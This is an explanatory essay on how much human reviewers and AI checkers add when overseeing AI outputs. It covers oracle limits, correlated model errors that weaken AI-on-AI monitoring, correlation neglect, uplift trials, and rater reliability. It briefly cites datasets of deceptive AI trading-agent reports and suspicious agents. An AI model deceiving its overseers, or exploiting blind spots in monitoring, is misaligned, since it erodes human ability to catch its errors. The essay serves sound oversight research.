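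The humans and AIs in Shi and colleagues' study were almost equally accurate, so unequal accuracy can't explain the results. The rules for choosing between human and AI answers failed to recognise the AI's errors, particularly on safety tasks. On the household-robot tasks and the two deception datasets, the consistency rule and a rule based on reading the question both missed the same 59% of available human corrections. On the other five datasets, they both missed only 3% or 4%. Sonnet often approved an unsafe robot task five times out of five, so the consistency rule rejected 39 correct human refusals. One fitted rule chose Gemini's answer every time and lost all 418 corrections that people could have made.

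A likely explanation is that an AI tends to guess differently each time when it lacks a fact, but repeats the same error when it misjudges a situation. Repeated sampling would reveal ignorance but not bad judgment. The results by task fit this fairly well. In the earlier study, the best unaided hybrid gained 1.6 points on fact-finding questions and nothing on any of the three deception datasets. In Shi and colleagues' study, the consistency rule beat Sonnet by 4.6 points on fact-finding but made no significant difference on deception. But it beat Gemini by only 0.4 points on fact-finding, so the pattern is not firm.

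Shi and colleagues took the earlier study's patterns of where people tend to be better and wrote them into instructions for another AI, which read each question and decided who should answer it. The resulting hybrid still averaged about a point below the AI alone.

### A human who flips a coin

The rules may have recovered so little of the opportunity because much of it was never recoverable. Suppose the chatbot company replaces its reviewer with someone who flips a coin. On an item with two possible answers, the coin is right half the time, regardless of the AI's answer. If the AI is right on 90% of items, the coin is right on half of the other 10%. The opportunity is therefore 5%, and the oracle scores 95%, which would halve the AI's errors. But the coin flips carry no information about any item, so their marginal value of information is zero under every loss function, and the best rule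 ignores them.

The coin appears to add more when the AI is less accurate. Paired with an AI that has Sonnet's 65.3% accuracy, it would create an opportunity of over 17%, compared with 12.7% for Shi and colleagues' raters. This comparison is a little unfair to the raters, because some of their items had many possible answers, and random guesses on free-text questions are so rarely right that they create almost no opportunity.

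However, four of the eight tasks offered only two answers, and the comparison is fair for those. On such items, a person who disagrees with the AI is right exactly when the AI is wrong. Disagreement is therefore useful for detecting AI errors only if it happens more often when the AI is wrong than when it is right. The coin disagrees half the time in both cases, and a reviewer who copies the AI never disagrees. The figures below follow from the accuracies that Shi and colleagues report for unaided raters and Sonnet on their test items.

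| Task | Opportunity with people | Opportunity with a coin | People disagree when AI is wrong | People disagree when AI is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the reply a user preferred | 17.0% | 23.3% | 36% | 46% |
| Spotting a deceptive message | 14.9% | 26.7% | 28% | 31% |
| Spotting a suspicious agent | 16.0% | 15.6% | 51% | 35% |
| Refusing unsafe robot tasks | 10.0% | 10.9% | 46% | 5% |

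The coin beats or roughly matches the raters on all four tasks. Worse, the opportunity ranks the tasks badly. It is largest for picking replies, where people disagreed with Sonnet somewhat more often when Sonnet was right. It is smallest for the robot tasks, where people's disagreement was an excellent alarm. (The difference for suspicious agents could be chance, since Sonnet made only 33 errors there.)

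A low error correlation doesn't show that a reviewer is useful, either. The errors of a reviewer who flips a coin have zero correlation with the AI's, which is lower than any human's in these studies. Adding random noise to a good reviewer's answers would also lower the correlation, but it would make the reviewer less useful.

The alarm test can also miss information because it pools all disagreements. On the deception task, people's disagreement looks worthless overall, but it looks useful for one group of items, reports by an AI trading agent that had received insider tips. Sonnet wrongly called 31 of the honest reports deceptive when people judged them correctly, and it caught only four deceptive ones that people missed. Going with people's judgment whenever Sonnet alone called a trading report deceptive would have worked well. Shi and colleagues found this pattern by looking through the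 answers afterwards, so it needs testing on new items, but it also appeared in Gemini's disagreements with people.

### What an oracle figure can establish

The dose checker from the first example has the same problem, although no coins are involved. The reviewer and the checker were both right on 640 of the 1,000 answers, only the reviewer was right on 160, only the checker on 140, and neither on 60. An oracle would score 94%, but the best possible rule based on the two verdicts scores 88%. When only the reviewer flagged an answer, it was unsafe 150 times and safe 50 times. The verdicts are the same in all 200 cases, so no rule based on them can separate the safe answers from the unsafe ones. The oracle can separate them because it uses the panel's findings.

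Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, state this as a theorem about choosing among several language models. They distinguish the oracle's gain over the best single model, the largest gain possible with the information available to a rule, and the gain an actual rule achieves. Each is at most as large as the one before, and the second can be zero however large the first is. The second corresponds to the available gain, and a failed rule doesn't prove that it is zero, since a better rule might succeed.

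They then tested eight small models on four benchmarks. The oracle's gain ranged from 9.7 to 30.7 points, and the best rule that used only the question recovered between 7.5% and 14.4% of it. Guessing could account for a good part of the rest. If eight people guessed independently on a four-option question, at least one would be right 90% of the time. On MMLU, a four-option exam covering 57 subjects, at least one of the eight models was right on 91% of questions, although the best model was right on only 61%. But the models weren't merely guessing, because the oracle still gained 20 points on school mathematics problems, where a blind guess is almost never right.

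Other studies of choosing among models are consistent with this. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compared 21 methods on five benchmarks and found that many reached about the same accuracy, far below the oracle's. More training data and larger models for reading the question added only 1.24 points on average. In *OrchSLM* (2026), the oracle's accuracy kept rising as the researchers added models to the pool, but the accuracy of the rule actually used typically peaked at three or four models. The gap between the oracle and the rule was small in mathematics and much larger on two multiple-choice tests, as expected if lucky guesses inflate the oracle's accuracy.

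Luck also affects the oracle's score because AIs often give different answers when asked the same question twice. Suppose two models each have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly. Any rule that must commit to one of them will be right half the time. The oracle gets credit if either is right, which happens 75% of the time if their answers are independent. Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, points out that the models' individual success rates don't determine this figure, which could be anywhere from 50% to 100% depending on how often both are right together.

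*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) measured how much this kind of luck can matter. For each science problem, its oracle chose how many of a model's attempts to include in a majority vote. The oracle appeared to beat a single attempt by 14 points for one model and 17 for another. Using different attempts to choose the number and to score the result cut these gains by more than 2 points, and a further check suggested that the original gains were overstated by 4 to 5 points.

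An oracle figure is still useful as an upper limit. If the opportunity is 1%, no rule for choosing between the human and AI answers can beat the AI by more than 1 point, so the company needn't look for one. For two-option items, the company can calculate a limit before paying the panel, because every disagreement is either opportunity or risk. The oracle therefore can't beat the better source by more than half the disagreement rate.

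This limit applies only to choosing between existing answers. Assistance can produce a right answer that neither side had alone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* included 11 low-confidence test items from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of extremely hard academic questions. Neither the unaided majority nor the AI got any right, so the oracle's score was zero. When the AI split the questions into subtasks for people to look up, the combined answers were right on two. The sample is tiny, but even one such case shows that assistance can exceed the oracle's score.

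### AIs that oversee other AIs

A company could also use a second AI instead of a human to check the first. The same four cells apply, with the second AI in the human's place. As before, a checker that makes the same mistakes as the first AI is effectively a copy of it.

Raw agreement between two models is a poor measure of how similar their errors are. If each is right 90% of the time, both will be right on 81% of items even if their errors are independent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) introduced CAPA, a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected by chance, and found that models' mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used a simpler measure, how often two models that are both wrong pick the same wrong answer. This rate was substantially higher for more accurate models and for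 models that shared a developer or a base architecture.

Part of this convergence may be harmless, because as models improve, the questions they still get wrong are increasingly those with a tempting wrong answer or a faulty answer key. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* acknowledges that its measure treats all wrong answers alike. For oversight, though, the cause of a shared error matters less than its effect, since a checker that chooses the same tempting wrong answer as the first AI won't flag it.

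*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier research. If each forecaster's errors vary equally, averaging three forecasters reduces the variance of the error by only 15% when the correlation is 0.77, compared with 53% when it is 0.2. The contrast with people may be exaggerated, because the human figures come from other studies. Even perfect forecasters would also have highly correlated errors on unpredictable events, because a surprising outcome makes them all wrong in the same direction.

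Shared errors matter in training as well as in checking. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker model labels the data used to train a stronger one, as a test of whether people could supervise an AI more capable than themselves. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found that the stronger model's gains depend heavily on differences between what the two models have learned.

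Shi and colleagues argue that people are better partners for an AI than another AI is. Errors had a correlation of 0.41 between people and models, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. People also corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, despite being less accurate overall. But random guessing would have an even lower correlation, and it would correct half of Sonnet's errors on two-option items. A fairer measure is how often the partner was right on items that only one of the two, Sonnet or its partner, got right. This was 45% for people and 44% for Gemini. People disagreed with Sonnet more often than Gemini did, but their disagreements were hardly any more reliable.

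## Why an assisted overseer may gain less than the AI offers

When a company shows the AI's output to the reviewer instead of combining their verdicts with a fixed rule, it benefits from the AI only as far as the reviewer uses it well. Amin and colleagues express this as an equation:

realised gain = v(A|H) − misuse penalty

The first term, the marginal value of information v(A|H), is what a perfect user would gain from the AI. The penalty measures how far the reviewer's decisions are from the perfect user's. Under squared error, for example, it is the average squared difference between the probability the reviewer states and the one a perfect user would state. If the penalty is larger than v(A|H), the reviewer does worse with the AI than without it.

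The equation assumes that the unaided reviewer makes the best possible use of what they know. A reviewer who starts out badly calibrated can gain more than v(A|H), as the house-price participants seem to have done.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose half the answers are unsafe, the reviewer is right about 80% of all answers, and the company adds a checker that copies the reviewer's verdicts. When the reviewer flags an answer, there is an 80% chance that it is unsafe, or odds of 4 to 1. If the checker also flagged it, and had reached its verdict independently and was equally reliable, the reviewer could multiply the odds by 4 again to get 16 to 1, which is a 94% chance. But this checker always flags what the reviewer flags, so its verdict adds no information and the chance is still 80%.

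A reviewer who says 94% anyway has counted the same evidence twice. Economists call this *correlation neglect*, and Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann found it in experiments where people combined information from several sources. In this example, it raises the average squared error from 0.16 to 0.18. The checker's marginal value is zero and the misuse penalty is 0.02, so the realised gain is −0.02.

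Double-counting can also lead to bad decisions. Suppose a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so the company should withdraw any answer with more than a 10% chance of being unsafe. Even answers that the reviewer judges safe have a 20% chance of being unsafe, so the company should withdraw them too. But when the checker agrees that such an answer is safe, a reviewer who double-counts estimates the chance that it is unsafe at 6% and leaves it online. The company's losses double, although the reviewer's verdicts are as accurate as before.

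### Low, middle and high overlap

A real AI usually repeats some of what the reviewer knows and adds something new. In Amin and colleagues' model, all clues are equally informative, and the *overlap* is the share of the AI's clues that the reviewer already has.

Suppose the reviewer has 20 clues about how dangerous an answer is, and that general knowledge about the chatbot's answers is worth another 20. On a scale where general knowledge alone gives an average squared error of 1, the reviewer's error is 0.50. Now the reviewer sees the AI's score and treats all its clues as new. If λ is the overlap and *a* is the number of the AI's clues divided by 20, the assisted reviewer's error is:

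average squared error = 1/(2 + a) + 2λa/(2 + a)²

The first term is what the error would be if none of the clues overlapped. The second is how much the overlap adds to the error, partly because the AI provides less new information and partly because the reviewer counts the shared clues twice. The table gives the errors for three AIs at three levels of overlap.

| AI's clues | AI alone | Assisted, 40% overlap | Assisted, 60% overlap | Assisted, 80% overlap |
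|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.800 | 0.484 | 0.504 | 0.523 |
| 15 | 0.571 | 0.443 | 0.483 | 0.522 |
| 25 | 0.444 | 0.402 | 0.450 | 0.497 |

When the overlap is below 50%, even a weak AI helps. At 40%, the assisted reviewer does better than either the reviewer or the AI alone until the AI has about 34 clues. After that, the company would do better to use the AI alone.

At 60% overlap, an AI with fewer than 8 clues increases the reviewer's error. If the AI has 5 clues, a reviewer who used it perfectly would reduce their error by 0.011, but the misuse penalty is 0.015. Between 8 and 24 clues, the assisted reviewer does better than either the reviewer or the AI alone. Above 24, the AI alone does best.

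At 80% overlap, the assisted reviewer is never the best choice. The company should rely on the reviewer alone until the AI has 20 clues, and then on the AI alone. An AI with 25 clues at this overlap has all 20 of the reviewer's and 5 more, so a perfect user would simply adopt its score and reach 0.444. The reviewer who double-counts gets only to 0.497. (In this example the high range begins at 75%. It begins later if the reviewer knows more relative to general knowledge.)

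Amin and colleagues conclude that if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better, the AI alone eventually beats the assisted person at any level of overlap. This depends on people not learning to use the AI better, because someone who combined their own judgment with the AI's perfectly would never do worse than the AI. The researchers suggest training people to notice shared evidence, or training AIs to predict what people miss.

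### People who trust the AI too little

The reviewer in this model knows exactly how reliable each source is and misjudges only how much they overlap. Real people may also give the AI too much or too little weight. A follow-up by the same team, *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), adds a trust factor that multiplies the weight a person would otherwise give the AI. A factor of 1 leaves that weight unchanged, and a factor below 1 means the person trusts the AI too little.

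Distrust can partly protect someone who ignores overlap. In the new model of yes-or-no decisions, a weak AI does harm only if the overlap exceeds 1 minus half the trust. With full trust the limit is 50%, as before. With a trust of 0.5 it rises to 75%, because the person gives less weight to everything the AI reports, including what they have already counted. But they also gain less from a good AI, and the AI alone outperforms them sooner.

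Kong and colleagues tested the model on ChatBench, an earlier experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Workers first answered alone, then talked to either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B and answered again. In 2,199 pairs of answers, accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%.

Assisted workers did not clearly outperform the better of the two sources. Workers with GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4o alone. Workers with Llama were right 79.5% of the time, compared with 78.7% for Llama alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

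The estimated trust was 0.285, so workers gave the AI less than a third of the weight they should have. When they disagreed with GPT-4o, they switched to its answer about 70% of the time. A simulated rule that better weighed the workers' answers against GPT-4o's followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy by 2.6 points. Double-counting can't have been the main problem, because the estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. The overlap was about 20% in mathematics and close to zero in moral reasoning.

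This probably overstates the workers' mistake. The rule used GPT-4o's success rate on each question over up to 50 attempts, while the workers saw a single conversation and could not know that rate. With Llama, the same rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers. Kong and colleagues suggest this is because the workers, unlike the rule, could judge whether Llama's reasoning made sense.

### Radiologists with an AI that beats most of them

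In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays. Sometimes the radiologists also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers judged the estimates against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

The AI had an AUC of 0.85 and was better than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined its predictions with the radiologists' own reached 0.88, so the radiologists could have gained from using the AI. Their estimates moved 18% closer to its predictions, but on average they became no more accurate. Clinical history, which the AI didn't have, reduced the radiologists' error by 4%.

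Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. The AI's predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and did harm when the AI was unsure. They also helped radiologists who would otherwise have been uncertain, and harmed those who would have been confident that the patient didn't have the condition.

Agarwal and colleagues show that if radiologists' only mistake were to give the AI too little weight, they might change too few decisions, but every change would be an improvement. Underweighting alone therefore can't explain why AI assistance makes some decisions worse. Of the models the researchers fitted to the radiologists' estimates, the best was one in which radiologists underweighted the AI and also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. The researchers also calculated who should decide each case,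 and for most patients the best choice was either the radiologist alone or the AI alone.

Other evidence complicates the double-counting explanation. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 people estimated the chance that the person in a photograph was over 21, saw an AI's recommendation and could then revise their estimate. When the AI recommended "over 21" to people who already put the chance above about 62%, their estimates hardly moved on average. Double-counting would have made them surer. For example, someone who was 70% sure and treated the AI as an independent source that was right 70% of the time would have moved to 84%.

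People revised most when the AI contradicted a confident belief, and the type of model that Agarwal and colleagues used fitted these revisions worse than two alternatives. Fewer than half of the participants individually showed the pattern of ignoring agreement, and guessing ages from photographs is very different from radiology. The experiment is still a reason to treat correlation neglect as one possible cause of the radiologists' errors, but it does not establish that everyone who uses an AI has this habit.

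Some radiologists trust an AI too much. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms with an AI's suggested rating, which the researchers had deliberately made wrong in 12 cases. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Because the researchers chose how often the AI was wrong, the experiment shows how much bad advice can reduce accuracy, but not whether a real AI would help or harm on balance. The problem may not be specific to AI. In another study, by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice did harm whether or not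 it was labelled as AI.

### When the combination loses to the AI

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI. The combination usually did better than people alone, but on average it did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

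Later results fit the pattern fairly well. In ChatBench, people using GPT-4o improved a lot but still did worse than GPT-4o alone. The raters in Jain and colleagues' study are a partial exception, since their fact-checking assistant worked best when it withheld its verdict.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) reports a larger gap between people and AI in a forecasting tournament. Language models, 346 managers and three investors with business-school training predicted which of 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. Fundraising was still under way, so nobody could look up the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the final ranking, compared with 0.45 for the best investor's ranking and 0.19 for the managers' combined ranking.

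Combining Gemini's ranking with the best investor's gave 0.67, worse than Gemini alone. Csaszar says "If you include a human in the mix, performance decreases" in a university press release by Smelser (2026), *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*.

That conclusion is too strong in general. The investor never saw Gemini's ranking, so the tournament tested hybridisation, not assistance. A poor way of combining two rankings can also hide a real contribution. If Gemini's and the investor's errors had been independent, a simple average would have had a correlation of about 0.73 with the results, slightly below Gemini's own, while the best weighting would have reached 0.77. The human can therefore know something useful even if averaging lowers the correlation.

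In this case, the investor's ranking probably contained very little useful information that Gemini's lacked. If the combined ranking was a simple average, the three correlations imply that the investor's and Gemini's rankings had a correlation of about 0.58. Adding the investor's ranking to Gemini's would then raise R² by only about 0.001, according to the semipartial correlation formula. That estimate is very uncertain, though, because it is based on 30 projects.

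Here as well, who predicted better depends on the measure. By correlation, the best investor was much better than the managers. But an investor cares mostly about finding the few big successes, and the five projects the managers ranked highest raised 85% as much as the actual top five, compared with 50% for the best investor's top five.

### Designs that measure the realised gain

To measure how much a reviewer gains from the AI, the company has to compare the decisions the reviewer makes with it to those the same reviewer would have made without it. The company can't observe both under identical conditions, and with any substitute comparison it can mistake the effect of something else for the effect of the AI.

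| Comparison | What can pass for the AI's effect |
|---|---|
| Different people with and without the AI | Differences in skill between the two groups |
| The same people on different cases | Practice, tiredness, habits learned from the AI |
| The same people on the same cases, weeks apart | Memory of the case or of the AI's advice |
| Each person before and after seeing the AI | A second look, attachment to the first answer |

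Random assignment removes systematic differences between groups but not chance differences, and experts vary so much that a study needs many of them to average those differences out. Radiologists are expensive, so Agarwal and colleagues used the other three comparisons instead and checked whether the results agreed.

In the first design, 159 radiologists assessed four sets of 15 patients, one set under each condition, in random order. In the second, 33 radiologists assessed the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between sessions. Their estimates moved towards the AI's prediction when they could see it, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session, which suggests they had forgotten it. In the third, 35 radiologists assessed 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The researchers found that practice made the radiologists faster but no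 more accurate, and that the main results were similar in all three designs.

ChatBench and the age-guessing experiment both recorded a judgment immediately before and after the AI's advice. This is easy to do and shows exactly which answers people change. But people may catch their own mistakes on a second look, which would make the AI appear more useful than it is. They may also stick to their first answer, or take less care over it because they know they will get help. Asking some participants to look again without the AI would measure the benefit of the second look, but not the other two effects. In ChatBench, a second look probably explains little of the 21-point rise on exam questions.

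Users' impressions are a poor substitute for any of these designs. In 2025, the evaluation group METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks done by 16 experienced software developers. The developers believed the tools had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer on tasks where the tools were allowed.

### When the decision hides the outcome

Sometimes the overseer's decision determines whether anyone learns the right answer. If a judge releases a defendant, the court finds out whether that person commits another crime. If the judge demands bail, the court never finds out what the person would have done if simply released. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*. The chatbot company would have the same problem if it had no panel and learned of dangers only from complaints about the answers it left online.

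*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that random assignment can still reveal whether advice reduces errors. Suppose a court gives a judge advice on 1,000 of 2,000 defendants, chosen at random. Without advice, the judge releases 700, of whom 140 commit another crime and 560 don't. With advice, the judge releases 650, of whom 110 commit another crime and 540 don't.

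With the advice, the judge has released 30 fewer people who go on to offend and 20 fewer harmless people. Because the court assigned the advice at random, both halves should contain about the same number of harmless people, so about 20 more of them must have faced bail unnecessarily. The advice has therefore prevented 30 errors and caused about 20, a net improvement of about 10. This calculation doesn't require knowing how many harmless defendants there were. The company could also weight the two kinds of error by how much harm each does.

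This method assumes that the advice affects defendants only through the judge's decision. That would be false if, for example, the judge told defendants their risk scores and they behaved differently as a result. The method also assumes that advice in one case doesn't affect decisions in another. A judge who sees the scores in half the cases may learn which traits lead to good scores and use that knowledge in the other half, which would make the advice look less useful than it is.

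Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to 1,891 cases from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The advice came from the Public Safety Assessment, a fixed formula that calculates risk scores from a person's age and criminal record. With the advice, the judge agreed with the formula about 5.6 percentage points more often, but the error rate did not change significantly. Providing the advice only when several risk scores were high would have reduced the error rate by about one percentage point.

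Comparing the judge with the formula acting alone is harder, because the trial had no group in which the formula decided. The formula would have released some people on whom the judge imposed bail, and nobody knows what they would have done if released. The data therefore give only a range for the difference, which is narrower when the judge and the formula usually agree. Even so, the formula clearly would have imposed bail unnecessarily more often than the judge did. Llama 3, a language model given the same facts, was too harsh in the same way.

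### Uplift trials

AI developers already use randomized trials, called *uplift trials*, to measure how much an AI would improve someone's ability to do something dangerous. One group gets the AI and the other gets only what is already available, usually the internet. This applies Sechrest's standard to dangerous uses of AI, since information that anyone could find with a search engine doesn't count as the AI's contribution.

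In a trial OpenAI published in January 2024, 50 biology experts and 50 students worked on written tasks about biological threats, with either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. On a ten-point accuracy scale, GPT-4 raised the experts' average by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25, but neither increase was statistically significant. Anthropic reported a larger effect in May 2025. In its trial, people with Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high on written plans as people with only the internet.

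AI's effect on doing the work may differ from its effect on planning it. In 2025, the research group Active Site had 153 novices attempt a series of biology tasks in a laboratory over eight weeks, again with or without AI. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, and the difference was not significant. Because so few people succeeded in either group, a trial of this size could have missed a substantial effect.

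A novice may gain nothing from an AI because it has nothing useful to offer, or because the misuse penalty cancels the gain when the novice doesn't know what to ask or which answers to believe. The second explanation is much less reassuring, since a more skilled user, or the same novice after some practice, could gain a lot from the same AI.

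## Measurement error in the human baseline and the answer key

Every reviewer's score includes some random error, so it is not a full record of what the reviewer knows. A reviewer who rates the same chatbot answer twice may give it 60 on Monday and 45 on Thursday without having learned anything in between. The calculations so far leave out this error, and an AI can seem to add information merely because its own scores contain less of it. The panel that writes the answer key also makes mistakes, which can favour the reviewer or the AI depending on how they arise.

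### Reliability and attenuation

*Reliability* is the share of a measure's variance that is not random error. The standard theory divides each score into a true score, which is the average the reviewer would give over many independent readings of the same answer, and an error that is unrelated to anything else. The true score is stable but not necessarily correct, so it includes a reviewer's consistent mistakes, such as always overrating alarming wording. If random errors make up half the variance, the reliability is 0.50, and two independent readings will correlate at 0.50. Researchers usually estimate reliability from such repeated readings.

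Random error weakens a measure's correlation with everything else, which psychologists call *attenuation*:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Averaging several ratings cancels some of the error. If each rating has reliability r and the errors are independent, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k ratings:

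reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With a single-rating reliability of 0.50, two ratings average to 0.67 and five to 0.83.

Experts' reliability can be much lower than 0.50 when they rate AI outputs. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented mental-health messages on eight qualities, such as correctness and likelihood of harm. The pooled reliability was 0.27 for one psychiatrist and 0.53 for the average of three, as the formula predicts. By the same formula, it would take 11 psychiatrists to reach 0.80. The three psychiatrists disagreed most about responses involving hallucinations, suicide and self-harm.

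What counts as error depends on the question, though. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI responses were. Agreement between people was low to moderate, at 0.33 to 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when the same person rated a pair again after a long delay, the new rating never differed from the old one by more than one point out of five. A test of whether an AI adds information that one particular reviewer lacks should therefore use that reviewer's repeat ratings, while a test about reviewers in general needs ratings from several.

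The psychiatrists' disagreements were also fairly consistent. One gave 92% of the responses a 2 out of 5 for acknowledging the chatbot's limits, having decided to give high marks only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI. Jafari and colleagues conclude from interviews that the three had different clinical philosophies, and that averaging their scores produces a compromise view that none of them holds. One psychiatrist's general strictness also counts as error in the figure of 0.27, but the intercept in a regression would remove it, so putting that figure straight into the attenuation formula would correct too much.

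### Controlling for a noisy measurement

Entering variables first in a regression may do little to control for them when they contain error, as Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) show in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*. They simulated 120 summer days on which ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths both rose with the temperature but had no other connection. Sales and deaths had a correlation of 0.49.

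Controlling for recorded temperature reduced this correlation to −0.02. When Westfall and Yarkoni instead controlled for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, the correlation between sales and deaths was still 0.33 and highly significant. They repeated the simulation 10,000 times, and a significant but false correlation remained after controlling for the ratings in 92% of runs.

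Controlling for a reviewer's noisy score is not the same as controlling for what the reviewer knows, so an AI's score can appear to add information even when it only reflects what the reviewer already knows.

Larger samples make this worse. The table gives Westfall and Yarkoni's false positive rates, which should be 5%. Before any measurement error, the new predictor and the outcome each have the listed correlation with the control variable. Both predictors have the same reliability.

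| Cases | Correlation | False positives at reliability 0.40 | False positives at reliability 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.5 | 20% | 9% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

The correlations in the table shrink as the samples grow, so the table understates the effect of sample size. With the correlation fixed at 0.3 and the reliability at 0.40, the rate would be about 9% with 300 cases, 48% with 3,000 and almost 100% with 30,000. The rate rises because the noisy control leaves a small association behind, which is easier to detect in a larger sample. More flexible models do not solve the problem either. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) found in simulations that a noisy control variable removed only part of the bias, and that more data did not remove the rest.

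Reporting effect size instead of significance doesn't help either. In another of Westfall and Yarkoni's examples, with 100 cases and reliabilities of 0.40, the true partial correlation was 0.01 but the average estimate was 0.22.

### An AI that knows nothing new

Suppose the reviewer and an AI read the same evidence about each answer and have no other information. That evidence would correlate 0.60 with the panel's ratings if it were read without error. The reviewer's reliability is 0.50, the AI's is 0.90, and their errors are independent.

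By the attenuation formula, the reviewer's scores correlate 0.60 × √0.50 = 0.424 with the panel's, and the AI's correlate 0.60 × √0.90 = 0.569. The reviewer's and the AI's scores correlate √(0.50 × 0.90) = 0.671 with each other. The semipartial correlation is:

(0.569 − 0.424 × 0.671) / √(1 − 0.671²) = 0.285 / 0.742 = 0.384

Its square is 0.147, so R² rises from 0.180 to 0.327. This increment is larger than AI 1's 0.123, and with 100 answers F would be about 21, even though this AI has no evidence beyond what the reviewer has.

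The regression result is correct. The AI's score is a second reading of the same evidence, so it helps cancel the errors in the reviewer's score. Another reviewer just like the current one would add 0.060 for the same reason. The AI adds more because its scores are more consistent. By the Spearman–Brown formula, they are as reliable as the average of nine such reviewers' scores.

If the company averages five reviewers' ratings, the reliability of the human baseline rises to 0.83 and its R² to 0.300, while the AI's increment falls to 0.036. With 20 reviewers, the increment would be 0.005. If the AI did have evidence of its own, the increment would level off above zero as the company added reviewers, so it helps to calculate the increment for one rating, two, three, and so on. The effect of averaging is also one reason to distinguish individual accuracy from majority accuracy in oversight studies.

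The same noise hides the reviewer's knowledge. If the analyst enters the AI's scores first, the reviewer's scores add only 0.003, although both have read the same evidence. Noise in the AI's scores would make the AI look less useful and the reviewer more useful. A company can reduce this noise by running the AI several times on each answer and averaging the scores.

### When a gain from reliability is enough

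Sechrest anticipated this problem. As Hunsley and Meyer explain, a new test may improve a prediction simply because it is more reliable than the old one. That gain is welcome if the aim is to predict as accurately as possible, but it is irrelevant to whether the test contributes unique information. Sechrest suggested correcting the correlations for attenuation and repeating the analysis to see how much of the increment came from reliability.

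The gain of 0.147 is therefore real for a company whose one reviewer reads each answer once. It is misleading only when someone uses it to support a different claim.

| Claim | Human baseline it requires | Increment in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The AI improves on one rating by this reviewer | One rating | 0.147 |
| The AI improves on a panel of five such reviewers | Average of five ratings | 0.036 |
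| The AI has information that the reviewers lack | Ratings corrected for error | 0 |

Even a company that cares only about the first claim may want to know where the gain comes from. A second human reading might provide part of the same gain, and although it might cost more, it needs no new technology. Reading the same evidence more consistently also can't reveal a danger that leaves no trace in it. If the company hopes the AI will catch things its reviewers could never see, it needs support for the last claim.

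### Random mistakes in the answer key

The answer key used to score both the human baseline and the AI only approximates the truth. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) distinguishes how often an AI agrees with the truth, which nobody observes, from how often it agrees with human reference labels. An AI can agree with the labels more often without being right more often.

If the panel's errors are random, they reduce every R² in the same proportion. With a panel reliability of 0.70, the reviewer's R² falls from 0.180 to 0.126 and the AI's increment from 0.147 to 0.103. The company would then need about 59 answers instead of 36 for an 80% chance of detecting the increment.

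Random mistakes in yes-or-no labels also make human and AI errors look more alike. Suppose a reviewer is right 80% of the time and an AI 90%, their errors are independent, and 10% of the labels are wrong at random. Measured against these labels, the reviewer scores 74% and the AI 82%. When both are right but the label is wrong, both are marked wrong, so the share of items that both seem to get wrong rises from 2% to 9%, and the error correlation rises from 0 to 0.26. Some of the overlap that researchers have found between human and AI errors may come from faulty answer keys.

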